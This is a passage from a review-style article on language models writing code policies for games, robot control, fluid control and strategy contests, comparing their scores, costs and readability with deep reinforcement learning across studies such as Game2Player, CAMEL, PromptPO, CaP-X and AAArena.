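Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for a different reason. The player must cross rooms full of traps and earns almost no points until a long series of moves has gone right, so a policy that improves by using its score has almost no feedback to learn from. In one early attempt, Codex searched through a network of game states and brought the player closer to its goal, but never scored a point. During the 57-game batch, one run reached 400 points with 86 stored moves, each lasting several frames. The whole route takes 1,769 frames, or about half a minute.

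The program plays these moves back with hardly any reference to what is on the screen. If the game started slightly differently, or a trap moved at a different moment, the player would carry on with the same moves and probably die. Weng presents the route as a boundary case and not as a general policy for the game. He thinks that games like this need programs with reusable sequences of moves, long-term memory and a way to resume a plan after something goes wrong. Deep RL also struggles when rewards are rare, so this is not a weakness of code alone. But it does show that a coding agent's general knowledge was not enough to replace exploration here. (The stored route is also an odd case for inspection. A reader can predict every action and still learn nothing about why it works.)

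### Web games with access to the game's state

The broadest test so far avoids the problem of perception. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 568 games from the web, from puzzles and card games to shooters and racing, into test environments. One coding agent, the Builder, prepared each game and defined its tasks. Another wrote a single code policy for each game, and that policy then played the game in real time.

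The programs could read only the parts of the game's internal state that a person could see on the screen or infer from it. These included exact positions, speeds, distances, health and the contents of a board, but not face-down cards, hidden mines, secret words or anything else the game had not yet revealed, such as where the next enemy would appear. If a program needed something visible on the screen that was missing from its input, the coding agent could ask the Builder to add it.

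Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of these requests on 20 games with 145 tasks, comparing environments built with and without such feedback. With GPT-6.1 Sol in every role, the programs solved 82 tasks with feedback and 62 without it, although the number of correctly built tasks was the same. In the shooter Strike Force Heroes, the program solved none of the five tasks at first because it could not read the positions of the player, the soldiers or the flags. It solved four after the Builder added those positions.

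Jiang and colleagues then used 50 games to compare the programs with vision-language players, which are models that look at a screenshot and choose the next action themselves. On about three-quarters of the games, the program made more progress than the best of four such models. The gaps were largest in games where timing matters. In racing games, the programs averaged 100% progress and the best vision-language players averaged 18%. In rhythm games, the figures were 80% and 33%.

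The four models in that comparison were not the strongest available. GPT-6.1 Sol, playing from screenshots, reached 62.7% progress across the same 50 games, and first-time human players reached 69.4%. The programs' per-game scores average roughly 75%, apparently higher than both. But the coding agent had practiced on each game and revised its program before the test, while the people and the vision-language players had no prior practice. The programs also received exact positions as numbers. However, they had to play in real time, while the game paused for the vision-language players to think. The study had no deep RL baseline, so it doesn't test the performance premise directly.

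On seven of the 50 games, the coding agent produced no acceptable program. The standard was fairly low, since a program for a game with several tasks had to complete at least two tasks and more than a quarter of the total. The failures include Celeste Classic 2, a platform game, and Mindustry Classic, which involves building factories and defenses. On another of the seven, Petal Quest, the best of the four vision-language players made 61% progress, so the failures were not simply the games that every player found hardest. On some other games, an accepted program did worse than a vision-language player. On SHIFT 2, for example, the program made 37% progress and the best of the four models made 65%.

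Programs are much cheaper to run than language models. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $55 per hour of play when it chose the actions itself. Writing a program with the same model took 3.4 hours and cost about $11, and the program then cost 13 cents per hour of play. Including the cost of writing it, the program is cheaper after about 12 minutes of play.

Jiang and colleagues used this saving to train a vision-language model with nine billion parameters. The programs played thousands of episodes, and their recorded actions supplied 88% of the training examples. The trained model made 31% progress on the 50 games, up from 14% before training. It scored far below the programs, but it plays from screenshots and had never trained on those games, whereas each program works for only one game and needs the Builder to prepare its input. This result is awkward for the substitution premise because the project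 produced hundreds of readable programs that play well, but used them mainly to train an opaque model that could play games no one had written a program for.

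## Continuous control and robots

In most of the games above, a program chose from a handful of buttons. A program that controls a robot must instead set a number for each motor, many times a second, which researchers call continuous control. They usually test it in the physics simulator MuJoCo, on bodies such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the flat two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Code policies have struggled on these bodies when simple rules set the motors' torques. They have done much better when a planner, an optimizer or a lower-level controller supplied the exact numbers.

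### Why torques are hard to write by hand

A torque is a twisting force at a joint. Its effect depends on the whole body, as the standard equation of motion shows:

M(q) q̈ + h(q, q̇) = τ + f

Here q lists the robot's position and joint angles, q̇ their speeds and q̈ their accelerations. The symbol τ stands for the joint torques, f is the force of the ground on the feet, and h covers gravity and the forces that come from moving. The matrix M(q) describes how the robot's mass is distributed in its current pose. It links the joints, so a torque at the hip also accelerates the knee and the torso, by an amount that depends on the pose. The ground force appears when a foot lands and vanishes when it lifts. A torque directly changes only acceleration, so its effect on the joint's angle builds up over later time steps.

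People usually describe movement in phrases such as "lift your knee sooner" rather than as a torque of 0.37 at the left hip at step 212. Ant needs eight torques at each of up to 1,000 steps, or up to 8,000 numbers per episode. Language models learn mostly from text, which contains plenty about how animals walk but presumably very little about sequences of torques.

Engineers often get round this with a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes the torque from a target angle q*:

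τ = kp (q* − q) − kd q̇

The kp term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the kd term damps the movement. This lets the program set target angles, which people can picture. The program still needs good values for kp and kd, and it must change the targets at the right moments.

### Early controllers

With one motor, a language model can find the numbers by guessing. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had an open model with 15 billion parameters evolve Python controllers. Each prompt contained two of the better programs so far and asked for an improvement. In one task, the program has to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. After about 10,000 samples, the search had found this rule, in which x is minus the angle from upright:

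```
if abs(x) < 0.5:              # within about 29 degrees of upright
    action = 5*x - 0.9*speed
else:
    action = np.sign(speed)   # push the way it is already moving
```

(The paper's restatement of the rule as a formula loses the minus sign. Under the paper's own equation of motion, the formula would push the pendulum over.)

In another task, the program moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. Bosio and Mueller read the evolved program and found conditions that could never hold, because the cup cannot travel that far. They deleted these conditions and added a rule that lowers the cup slightly when the ball swings above it. Over 10,000 episodes, the edited program missed the ball much less often. Readable code helped here, though the program was only about 25 lines long. The study had no deep RL baseline.

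Walking robots were much harder to control. In *CAMEL*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0, a Google language model, to write complete controllers for three MuJoCo robots. The prompt described each robot's body, but Gemini got no results from test runs. It wrote five programs per robot, and people chose one of the five after watching videos. The table compares the chosen programs' scores with those of trained networks.

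| Robot | Chosen program | Highest-scoring program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 408 | 1,007 | 3,245 |
| Walker2d | 225 | 1,021 | 3,965 |
| Ant | 382 | 612 | 5,241 |

People had to choose the program because the scores were misleading. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns 1,000 points, while one that hops forward and then falls can earn less. The program that scored 1,007 was therefore probably standing still. The program people chose did hop, though it scored only 408.

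Zhao and colleagues meant these programs to guide the training of a neural network, not to control the robots alone. They kept the network's actions within 0.3 of the program's choice and phased out this limit over the first fifth of training. The network learned faster on Hopper and Ant but not on Walker2d, where the program could only stand or tilt. The final agent was the network, so the substitution premise fails here by design. The scores also come from unrevised first drafts by a now-old model, so they are more a starting point for comparison than an upper limit.

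*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* added revision and a proper deep RL comparison. Its system, MLES, prompted GPT-4o-mini to fix a program, given its code and images of its behavior. MLES and the deep RL methods had the same number of episodes, and each experiment ran five times. On Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means the spacecraft landed every time. The programs averaged 1.09 on the five starting conditions used in development, and PPO averaged 1.03. On ten test starts, the averages dropped to 0.82 for the programs and 0.85 for PPO. On Car Racing, where the program steers from images, the programs averaged 96.4 out of 100 on test tracks and PPO averaged 94.5.

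The images helped, since an otherwise similar search without them averaged only 79.3 on the test tracks. Using a stronger model to write the programs also helped. GPT-5-mini reached a perfect score on the development tracks in well under 2,000 requests, even without the starting program supplied in the main experiments. These are good results, but neither task involves joint torques. The lander fires one engine or none, and the car steers, accelerates and brakes, which are all actions people already have words for.

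### Leaving the constants to an optimizer

In their 2024 paper, Bosio and Mueller had suggested that a language model should write only the skeleton of a controller and leave the numbers to an optimizer. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, built such a system. It splits the search in two:

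max over programs p [ max over constants θ of R(p, θ) ]

R is the return. The language model handles the outer search, over programs, and a numerical optimizer handles the inner search, over their constants. When the model writes a new program, the system replaces every number in it with an adjustable parameter. The optimizer then tries 100 random changes to the parameters, tests each in simulation, and keeps those that help. The system stores programs by structure, so two that differ only in their constants count as one, and the model doesn't see the same idea twice in a prompt.

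The table shows the scores with and without the optimizer, given the same amount of time.

| Task | Outputs | Without optimizer | With optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 1 | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 2 | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 6 | 159 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 12 | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 (a commercial robot dog, simulated) | 12 | 34 | 153 |

The gain is 11% with one output and more than fourfold on the A1, as one would expect if coupled numbers are the main difficulty. The absolute scores are harder to judge because the study gives no deep RL score for any task. The A1 walked backwards, as the task required, at about 1.5 metres per second. The cheetah and A1 programs also output target joint angles, and a lower-level controller works out the torques. The model that wrote the programs had only seven billion parameters, so a current one might need less help.

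All five programs are under 35 lines, but they are less clear than their length suggests. The cheetah's program stores six values in variables called `vel` and `ang_vel`, for velocity and angular velocity. According to the program's own description, its input begins with eight positions, followed by nine velocities, so five of those six values are positions. The optimizer found constants that work anyway, so testing would not reveal the mistake, and a reader who trusted the names would misunderstand the gait. The ball-in-cup program checks whether a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true.

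### PromptPO on 19 tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill ran a much broader comparison with deep RL. Their system, PromptPO (prompted policy optimization), gives Gemini 3 Pro descriptions of the observations and actions and the reward function, all as Python code, but not the rules by which the environment changes.

Gemini first writes a function that summarizes an episode in a few statistics, such as the minimum and average of quantities related to the reward. It then writes ten candidate policies. PromptPO tests each one in the environment and sends the one with the highest average return back to Gemini with its statistics. Gemini writes three or four sentences comparing this policy with the best policies of earlier rounds, and uses these notes to write ten more. If a program crashes, Gemini receives the error and rewrites the program. Final scores were lower with five candidates per round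 than with ten, while 20 candidates used more environment steps.

The table compares the results with those of the best deep RL algorithm tried on each task. Each average is over three runs with different random seeds.

| Tasks | Number | Result for PromptPO |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseWorld grids | 5 | Matched deep RL on all five, but neither solved two of them |
| Point Maze | 1 | Matched, with about a seventh of the steps |
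| Meta-World robot arm | 4 | Matched on three, with less than a seventh of the steps on average; won on one |
| Insulin dosing, pandemic rules, motorway merging | 3 | Matched on pandemic rules, with less than a sixtieth of the steps; won on two |
| MuJoCo bodies | 6 | Matched or won on two; lost on four |

In total, PromptPO matched or beat deep RL on 15 of the 19 tasks and used less than a tenth of the steps on 11. With only three runs per task, small differences in return don't mean much, but a tenfold difference in steps is less likely to be luck. The baselines were fairly strong on the robot bodies, where the researchers took the best of PPO, SAC and TD3. SAC and TD3 reuse old experience, so they usually need fewer steps than PPO. On the three applied simulations, PPO was the only baseline.

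All four losses were on MuJoCo tasks: Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Inverted Pendulum, which involves balancing a pole on a cart. PromptPO also needed many more steps than deep RL to match it on Swimmer. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that the form of the actions explains the pattern. In Meta-World, the program sets how far the robot's hand moves and the simulator works out the joints, whereas in MuJoCo the program sets torques. The joint counts support this explanation. The Meta-World arm has seven joints and Hopper has only three, so the number of joints can't be the main obstacle when the simulator handles them.

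The structure of the controllers may also explain the losses. On every robot task, Gemini wrote a proportional controller, which pushes harder the further something is from its target, and spent the later rounds tuning it. A walking robot needs a rhythm, and this kind of controller has no clock to provide one. The feedback consisted of returns and a few statistics per episode, which may have been too little to reveal that this structure was wrong. PromptPO therefore didn't find good torque policies, but code may still be able to express them.

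### Programs that plan in NoiseWorld

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill invented NoiseWorld so that Gemini couldn't have seen solutions to it in training. Each board is a random 10×10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, loses a point per step and earns 1,000 for reaching the bottom right within 100 steps. Some cells are walls. Others hold the agent in place with some probability, send it back to the start with some probability, or end the episode with a 1,000-point penalty. The policy sees a map with a number for each cell type, but nobody tells Gemini what the numbers mean.

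Gemini responded by writing planners. Some programs used Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network. Others used value iteration, a textbook method that repeatedly updates an estimate V of how much reward the agent can still collect from each cell s:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r + V(s′)]

For each action a, the sum is the immediate reward r plus the value of the new cell s′, averaged over the cells where the agent might end up. The program takes the action with the highest average. It isn't given the probabilities P, so it estimates them from earlier moves, and it replans at every step.

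On the three easier boards, Gemini wrote the best program in its first batch of ten, before it received any feedback. It applied planning methods from its training to boards it can't have memorised. This falls between recalling a solution and working one out, and it counts in favour of code policies on unfamiliar tasks, provided a standard algorithm fits them.

On the two harder boards, reaching the goal gives no reward unless the agent has visited a pair of special cells in order. Neither PromptPO nor deep RL discovered this rule, but Gemini wrote a near-optimal policy when the prompt included it. The two boards still count among the 15 successes because PromptPO and deep RL did equally badly on them. Without these boards, the total is 13 successes out of 17.

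### Ant, from a rhythm to a planner

*Learning Beyond Gradients* shows that a coding agent can do much better at torque control if it can experiment more freely. For Ant, Weng asked Codex to write a program without a neural network, keep records of every round, and keep raising the score, but he let Codex choose the method.

Codex worked out what each observation meant and then wrote a rhythmic gait. Each leg has its own clock, and the left and right legs run half a cycle apart. Sine waves set the target angles of the hips and ankles, and a PD controller turns these into motor commands. The table shows how the score changed as Codex revised the program.

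| Version | Score | Environment steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic gait | 2,291 | 5,000 |
| Feedback on heading, new settings | 2,858 | 20,000 |
| Faster waves added to the basic rhythm | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| First version with planning | 3,636 | 62,000 |
| Planner starts from its previous plan | 5,165 | 85,000 |
| Faster gait, larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |
| Gait adapts to the robot's speed | 6,146 | 106,300 |

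At 3,162, a broad search over the gait's settings produced no reliable gain, so Codex added the model-predictive control (MPC) described earlier. The action at time t becomes

aₜ = clip(gₜ + c₁, −1, 1)

where gₜ is the gait's own action and c₁ is the first correction in the best plan. In the later versions, each search starts from the previous plan, which the program changes at random and then smooths. The clip keeps the command within the motors' limits.

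The score of 6,146 comes from a single episode. When Weng reran the final program for five episodes, it averaged 6,006, with a low of 5,777. He describes this as within the usual range for deep RL but gives no baseline. For a rough comparison, the trained network that Zhao and colleagues used scored 5,241 on Ant, though details of the reward may differ between versions of the task. The gait alone reaches about 60% of that score, and the version with planning exceeds it.

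The gait's score is encouraging because it is about eight times that of Gemini's chosen first draft in *CAMEL* and shows that code can express a decent walk without look-ahead. But nearly half of the final score depends on the planner, which runs a local copy of the MuJoCo simulator before every action. PPO makes much heavier use of the simulator during training, but once trained, it acts on the observation alone. The comparison is therefore between a controller that can test its actions in advance and one that can't. A fairer test would give a trained network the same planner, or run the planner without the gait, but Weng reports neither.

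The copy also has the right body and physics. Engineers use MPC on physical robots, but their models are approximate, and a foot may slip where the model predicts it will grip. The Ant result does not show how much of the planner's gain would remain with an approximate model.

On HalfCheetah, a program that combines rules for gait and posture with a planner averaged 11,837 over five episodes, with a low of 11,735. Weng again places this average in the usual range for deep RL. He gives no score for the rules without the planner, so how much the rules contribute is unknown.

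### Controlling fluids without a simulator to consult

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* is a better test of rules alone, because it banned this kind of look-ahead. Its 13 tasks involve changing how a fluid moves, for example by using jets to steady the wake behind a cylinder or heaters to calm a layer of warm fluid. The best programs beat the strongest of PPO, SAC and TD3 on eight tasks and tied on two.

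One of the clearest wins was on turbulent flow through a channel, where the program acts on the fluid at both walls to reduce drag. It cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. At each point on a wall, the program computes

s = −0.264 v̂ + 0.211 û

where û is the fluid's speed along the wall and v̂ its speed away from it, both rescaled relative to the rest of that wall. It then averages s with neighbouring points, subtracts the wall's mean and limits the result to between −0.3 and 0.3. Removing the rescaling destroyed most of the benefit, and removing the û term also cost a lot.

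This program sets many outputs without a planner, but that doesn't contradict the argument about coupled torques. The number of outputs matters less when they can all follow the same rule, as the points on the wall can. An ant's hip and ankle, by contrast, need different commands at different moments.

The physics can also be visible in the code. In one task, the program has to use five jets to flatten waves in a thin film of liquid flowing down a surface, but its sensors are upstream of the jets. It summarizes the shape of the incoming wave, waits 11 steps for the wave to arrive and then fires the jets. An engineer can follow this reasoning, but the constants are harder to interpret. For example, the summary multiplies the wave's curvature by 0.9217264, and the paper warns against reading physical meaning into such numbers. The seven decimal places suggest that Codex found them by numerical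 search, much as the optimizer does in Bosio and colleagues' system. When the researchers doubled the number of jets, Codex kept the program's structure and changed four constants, and after about 500 episodes the program beat the best deep RL result.

Some of the programs ignore their sensors, so they would act the same way if the flow changed unexpectedly. The program for an object that vibrates in a flow follows a fixed schedule built from 18 numbers, and the program for mixing a fluid switches between two actions every 42 steps.

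The cylinder task gives the most detailed comparison with neural networks. The program scored −0.124, slightly below SAC's 0.0005. The researchers then ran each controller for 400 steps instead of the usual 80. PPO lost control of the wake soon after step 80, while the program and SAC stayed stable throughout. Because SAC also remained stable, the result is evidence against PPO more than against deep RL.

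The researchers also gave all three controllers the same 400 observations and compared their actions, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Pair | Average difference | Within 0.05 of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Program and PPO | 0.285 | 21.75% of cases |
| Program and SAC | 0.341 | 14.5% of cases |
| PPO and SAC | 0.173 | Not reported |

The paper concludes that the program and PPO learned compatible strategies, since they behaved more alike once the wake had settled. That conclusion seems generous, because the two networks were closer to each other than either was to the program, and the program and PPO were more than 0.05 apart in almost four out of five cases. A person who understood the program could not predict what the PPO network does. The program is also less readable than most of the others, because it uses a "learned vector" of weights to reduce all its sensor readings to one number.

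On this task, the program's score fell to −0.333 when it could use data from the whole flow instead of a limited set of sensors. On a heated-fluid task, the programs' performance barely changed as the number of observations fell from 192 to 48, while TD3's got steadily worse. Both did badly with 12 observations.

Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the code. Across seven of the smaller tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 had an average normalized score of 1.13, Claude Fable 5 had 0.98, Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.88 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.50. PromptPO also used Gemini 3 Pro, so some of its losses on MuJoCo may be due to that model rather than to code policies in general.

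### Robot arms and cameras

Robots that handle objects have to find them first, usually with a camera. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. The models' programs call functions written by people instead of setting torques directly, and the study varied how much of the work those functions did.

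| Level | Functions available | Source of object positions |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Ready-made actions | Exact values from the simulator |
| S2 | Ready-made actions | Cameras |
| S3 | Basic functions, with examples of their use | Cameras |
| S4 | Basic functions, without examples | Cameras |

A basic function might outline an object in an image, or solve for the joint angles that put the gripper at a given point. At the lower levels, the model has to combine several of these functions to do what one ready-made action does at S2. Each model had 100 trials per task at each level. It wrote one program per trial and could not revise it.

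Average success fell steadily from S1 to S4, partly because more programs crashed and partly because those that ran failed more often. The people who wrote the functions therefore deserve some of the credit for the success at the higher levels. The same is probably true of earlier robot systems that relied on ready-made actions. At S4, no model matched programs by human experts, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average, but this is partly because the experts could run and debug their programs first.

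Fu and colleagues then let the models continue after a failure within the same trial. A model could see its program's printed output and error messages, then write another program that started from wherever the robot had stopped. This raised success for most models. Adding raw camera images made the results worse than text alone, but adding a separate vision-language model's written descriptions of what had changed improved them. With these descriptions, models using the basic functions could do as well as models using the ready-made ones.

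These systems fit the definition of a code policy loosely at best, and some do not fit it. The table lists what each method in this section uses while the task is running.

| Method | What the program outputs | What else runs during the task |
|---|---|---|
| MLES | Engine or driving commands | Nothing |
| PromptPO | Torques, hand movements, doses and other settings | Nothing |
| Structure plus optimizer | Target joint angles, in the cheetah and A1 tasks | A lower-level controller |
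| Weng's Ant and HalfCheetah | Motor commands | A copy of the simulator |
| Flow control | Settings for jets, heaters and similar devices | Nothing |
| CaP-X, one program per trial | Calls to robot functions | Neural perception and motion planning |
| CaP-X, several programs per trial | Calls to robot functions | The same, plus a language model |

When a CaP-X program runs without revision, its decisions are in the code, but it relies on neural networks to locate objects, as the program that brakes for pedestrians does. One of its perception functions uses Molmo 2, a vision-language model, so even these programs may still depend on a language model as they run. When the author model writes new programs during the trial, the whole system is no longer a code policy.

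Vision-language-action models, the leading neural approach to robot control, take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Fu and colleagues report that their best system, CaP-Agent0, has success rates similar to those of such models, and sometimes higher, without training data for the specific tasks. They also report near-human reliability on several tasks, in simulation and on physical robots. But CaP-Agent0 relies on several rounds of programming per trial, written descriptions of the camera images, a library of functions saved from earlier successes, and multiple models writing code in parallel. Its results are therefore evidence that language models can control robots by writing code as they go, but not that a finished program could do the same.

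## Text and strategy games with many rules and opponents

In a game with opponents, a strategy that beats one player may lose to the next, whereas a program that balances a pole faces the same physics in every episode. Code policies have still done well in such games, including against large collections of human-written programs. It is harder to tell whether they match deep RL, because most of the studies had no neural opponent.

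### What an opponent changes

Against someone who always plays rock, the best policy in rock-paper-scissors is to play paper every time. Against someone who notices this, it is a terrible policy. Game theorists call the best policy against a given set of opponents a best response:

π* = argmax_π E_{π′∼σ} [u(π, π′)]

Here u is the payoff, and σ gives the probability of meeting each opponent π′. If σ changes, π* usually changes too. A player can avoid this problem with an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move at random with equal probability. But this strategy gains nothing on average, even against someone who always plays rock. A good program therefore has to exploit weak opponents without becoming predictable.

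*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this definition. The system keeps a pool of Python programs and computes an equilibrium mixture of them. A language model then writes a program to beat that mixture, the new program joins the pool, and the process repeats. The usual version of this method trains a neural network in each round instead, so the system can be compared directly with deep RL.

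They tested the results on repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from old competitions, and on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. The score is an agent's average winnings against the test opponents, minus an estimate of how badly an opponent can exploit it.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Code policy, revised step by step | 122.1 | 34.0 |
| Code policy, evolutionary search | 25.4 | 44.9 |
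| Deep RL in the same framework | −532.1 | −45.0 |
| Best other method without a language model | 148.5 | 39.8 |
| Language model (70 billion parameters) choosing each move | 155.2 | Not reported |

At rock-paper-scissors, the programs easily beat a deep RL network, but the network was a very weak opponent, since even random play would have scored about 0. An existing learning method called ContRM did better than any of the programs. In Leduc hold'em, the best programs narrowly beat CFR+, a standard poker solver, but there were only three test opponents, one of which always calls and another always folds.

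The rock-paper-scissors programs are quite elaborate, with several predictors of the opponent's next move, some based on long sequences of earlier moves. Hennes and colleagues note that the language model's training data probably included writing about rock-paper-scissors strategies, though the model still had to respond to new mixtures of opponents.

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar pool of programs for a game in which two players each control a ball and try to push the other's out of a ring. A new program joins the pool once it wins more than 60% of its matches against the programs already in it. The final program won every reported match against random play and against programs written using three simpler prompting methods. These are weak opponents, and the study had no deep RL baseline.

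### From legal moves to a complete policy

Language models sometimes lose games by breaking the rules. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in a recent chess competition. They had the same model write a program to prevent illegal moves, with one function that proposes moves and another that checks whether they are legal.

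The system keeps every version of the program in a tree and chooses which one to revise next by Thompson sampling. This method draws a random estimate of how promising each version is, based on its record so far, and picks the version with the highest estimate. Versions with good records are chosen most often, but those with few tests still get a chance. The chosen version plays ten copies of the game until it makes an illegal move or crashes. The language model then receives up to five failures and rewrites the code. It revises both functions if the checker approved an illegal move, but only the function that proposed the move if the checker rejected it.

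The system wrote programs for 145 text games, including chess and checkers, and the finished programs allowed no illegal moves in testing. In most of the experiments, Gemini still chose each move and the program only rejected illegal ones. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games and lost 38%.

Lou and colleagues then removed the language model from play and had the program choose the moves itself. This required a new score for the search:

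H = 0 after an illegal move, and otherwise H = 0.5 + 0.5r

Here r is the game's final reward, between 0 and 1. A program that follows the rules but loses still gets 0.5, so the search can find programs that follow the rules before it finds ones that win. The search took about 89 revisions per game on average.

On 16 one-player games, such as 2048, blackjack and a sliding-tile puzzle, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model set to think at length before each move, averaged 0.844, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.707. The programs beat GPT-5.2-High on only three games, lost on five and tied on eight, but their average was higher because they won by larger margins than they lost by.

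The difference in the averages is also very small. A perfect play earns one point, and GPT-5.2-High played each game five times, so a lead of 0.026 amounts to about two points over 80 plays. The programs had up to 256 rounds of practice, while GPT-5.2-High had none. The cost saving is much clearer. Testing GPT-5.2 with and without extended thinking cost about $640, and running the programs cost almost nothing.

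This work had no deep RL baseline either. Lou and colleagues hope to distill their specialized programs back into the language model. The final product would then be an opaque model, as in the project that trained a model on programs playing web games.

This last experiment left out two-player games because they require reasoning about the opponent's strategy, which often takes a search through possible moves during play. A program could do this search, but it would need an accurate model of the game, which is difficult to write for text games.

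### Writing the rules and searching through them

Another way to use a language model is to have it write the rules of the game as code and leave the choice of moves to a search algorithm. Lehrach and colleagues developed this approach, called a code world model, in 2025. Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, explains how it works. (Murphy is also one of the researchers behind *AutoHarness*.)

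The language model receives a description of the rules and records of past games. It writes a function that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. Each recorded move becomes a test of this function, and the language model revises the code using the tests that failed.

The finished program chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations of the game, tries the moves that have done well so far more often, and then plays the most promising one. It simulates the opponent's replies by assuming that the opponent plays the same way it does. The language model can speed this up by writing a function that estimates how good a position is, so that the program doesn't have to simulate every game to the end. The system generates several of these functions and chooses between them with a tournament.

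Card games are harder because part of the position is hidden. The language model must also write code that guesses the hidden cards from what the player has seen. If the training records never reveal those cards, getting the code right can take hundreds of attempts. Murphy says that gin rummy was too hard.

When a game involves chance, passing tests may not be enough to show that the model's code is correct. Suppose the game uses a four-sided die but the code uses a six-sided one. Every recorded roll is possible with either die, so a test that only checks whether each roll could have happened will miss the mistake. Comparing probabilities reveals it, because after ten rolls the recorded sequence is (6/4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely with the correct die.

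The finished program is a code policy, but its moves are as hard to predict from the source code as those of Weng's walking robot. A reviewer can still check whether the program implements the game's rules correctly. The tests Murphy describes don't show how the approach compares with deep RL, because the opponents were Gemini, random play and the same kind of search using the true rules.

Murphy argues that a fixed code policy struggles against opponents because their behavior may change and because strong play often requires search during the game. Both reasons are plausible, but programs made mostly of fixed rules have done surprisingly well in competitions.

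### Twelve games from a student competition

Tsinghua University holds a yearly contest in which people write programs to play a newly invented game. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* turns 12 of these games, including maze chases, tower defense and battles between armies, into a benchmark called AAArena. The opponents are 1,920 archived programs from the contests, including multiple versions from some contestants.

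Each author model gets the rules, the software for writing a player, the leaderboard and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It can't see the code of the other programs, but it can choose up to 128 opponents to play and then study detailed replays of the matches. It can also test its program against the whole collection up to 16 times. Each full test produces an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a difference in rating predicts the expected score:

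p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_opponent − r)/400))

The program's rank is one plus the number of human programs with a higher rating. Its official result is the best of its full tests, so a bad revision late in the run doesn't lower it. The study ran each model three times on each game and reports the median.

Of the seven author models, Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the other six ran in Codex, so the tool may account for part of any difference between Opus and the rest. In the table, rule size is the number of elements in a formal description of a game's rules. For comparison, Go has 501 and chess has 1,551.

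| Game | Rule size | Human programs | Best rank | Models ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 | 7 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 | 3 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 | 0 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 | 6 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 | 0 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 | 0 |
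| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 | 0 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 | 0 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 ranked first in six of the twelve games. GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, each ranked first in four of those six. No model ranked first in the other six games, but the best model-written program in each still ranked above more than 90% of the human-written programs.

These results are impressive, but the human programs are frozen. In the original contests, people could study a new rival and change their programs, whereas here only the author model can adapt. It also gets its full test results during development, so the final ranks don't show how well its programs would do against new opponents. And a program can rank first by rating without beating the top human program in a direct match.

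#### Does the length of the rules matter?

Models topped five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if rule length made no difference. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 games have a first place. In 36 of them, exactly five of the six are games with short rules, and in one, all six are. The probability is therefore

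(36 + 1) / 924 ≈ 0.04

or about 0.08 if an equally uneven split in the other direction also counts. This is weak evidence by the usual standard of 0.05.

However, the test ignores the order of the games within each half. A rank-sum test, which uses the full order, gives a probability of about 0.009, so the pattern is probably not just luck.

The more serious problem is that the six games with the shortest rules also have the fewest human programs. Ordering the games by number of opponents instead of rule length gives the same result on both tests. It is easier to beat the best of 44 programs than the best of 323, so the data can't show whether the author models failed because the rules were long or because the competition was stronger.

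A game with short rules can still be difficult. Go has the shortest rules by this measure, but it took decades to write a program that could beat the best human players.

#### How one program climbed to second place

An author model uses replays in Dorado, a game in which each player recruits heroes, sends them to mine gold and tries to destroy the other player's base. With GLM-5.3 as the author model, the program rose from rank 41 to rank 2.

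Most of the early progress came from using the mines properly. Sending several heroes to one mine produces no more than the fastest of them would alone, and most mines are open only part of the time. The model changed the program to ignore dead heroes when counting who was at each mine, spread the living ones out, and track opening times. These changes brought the program to rank 14.

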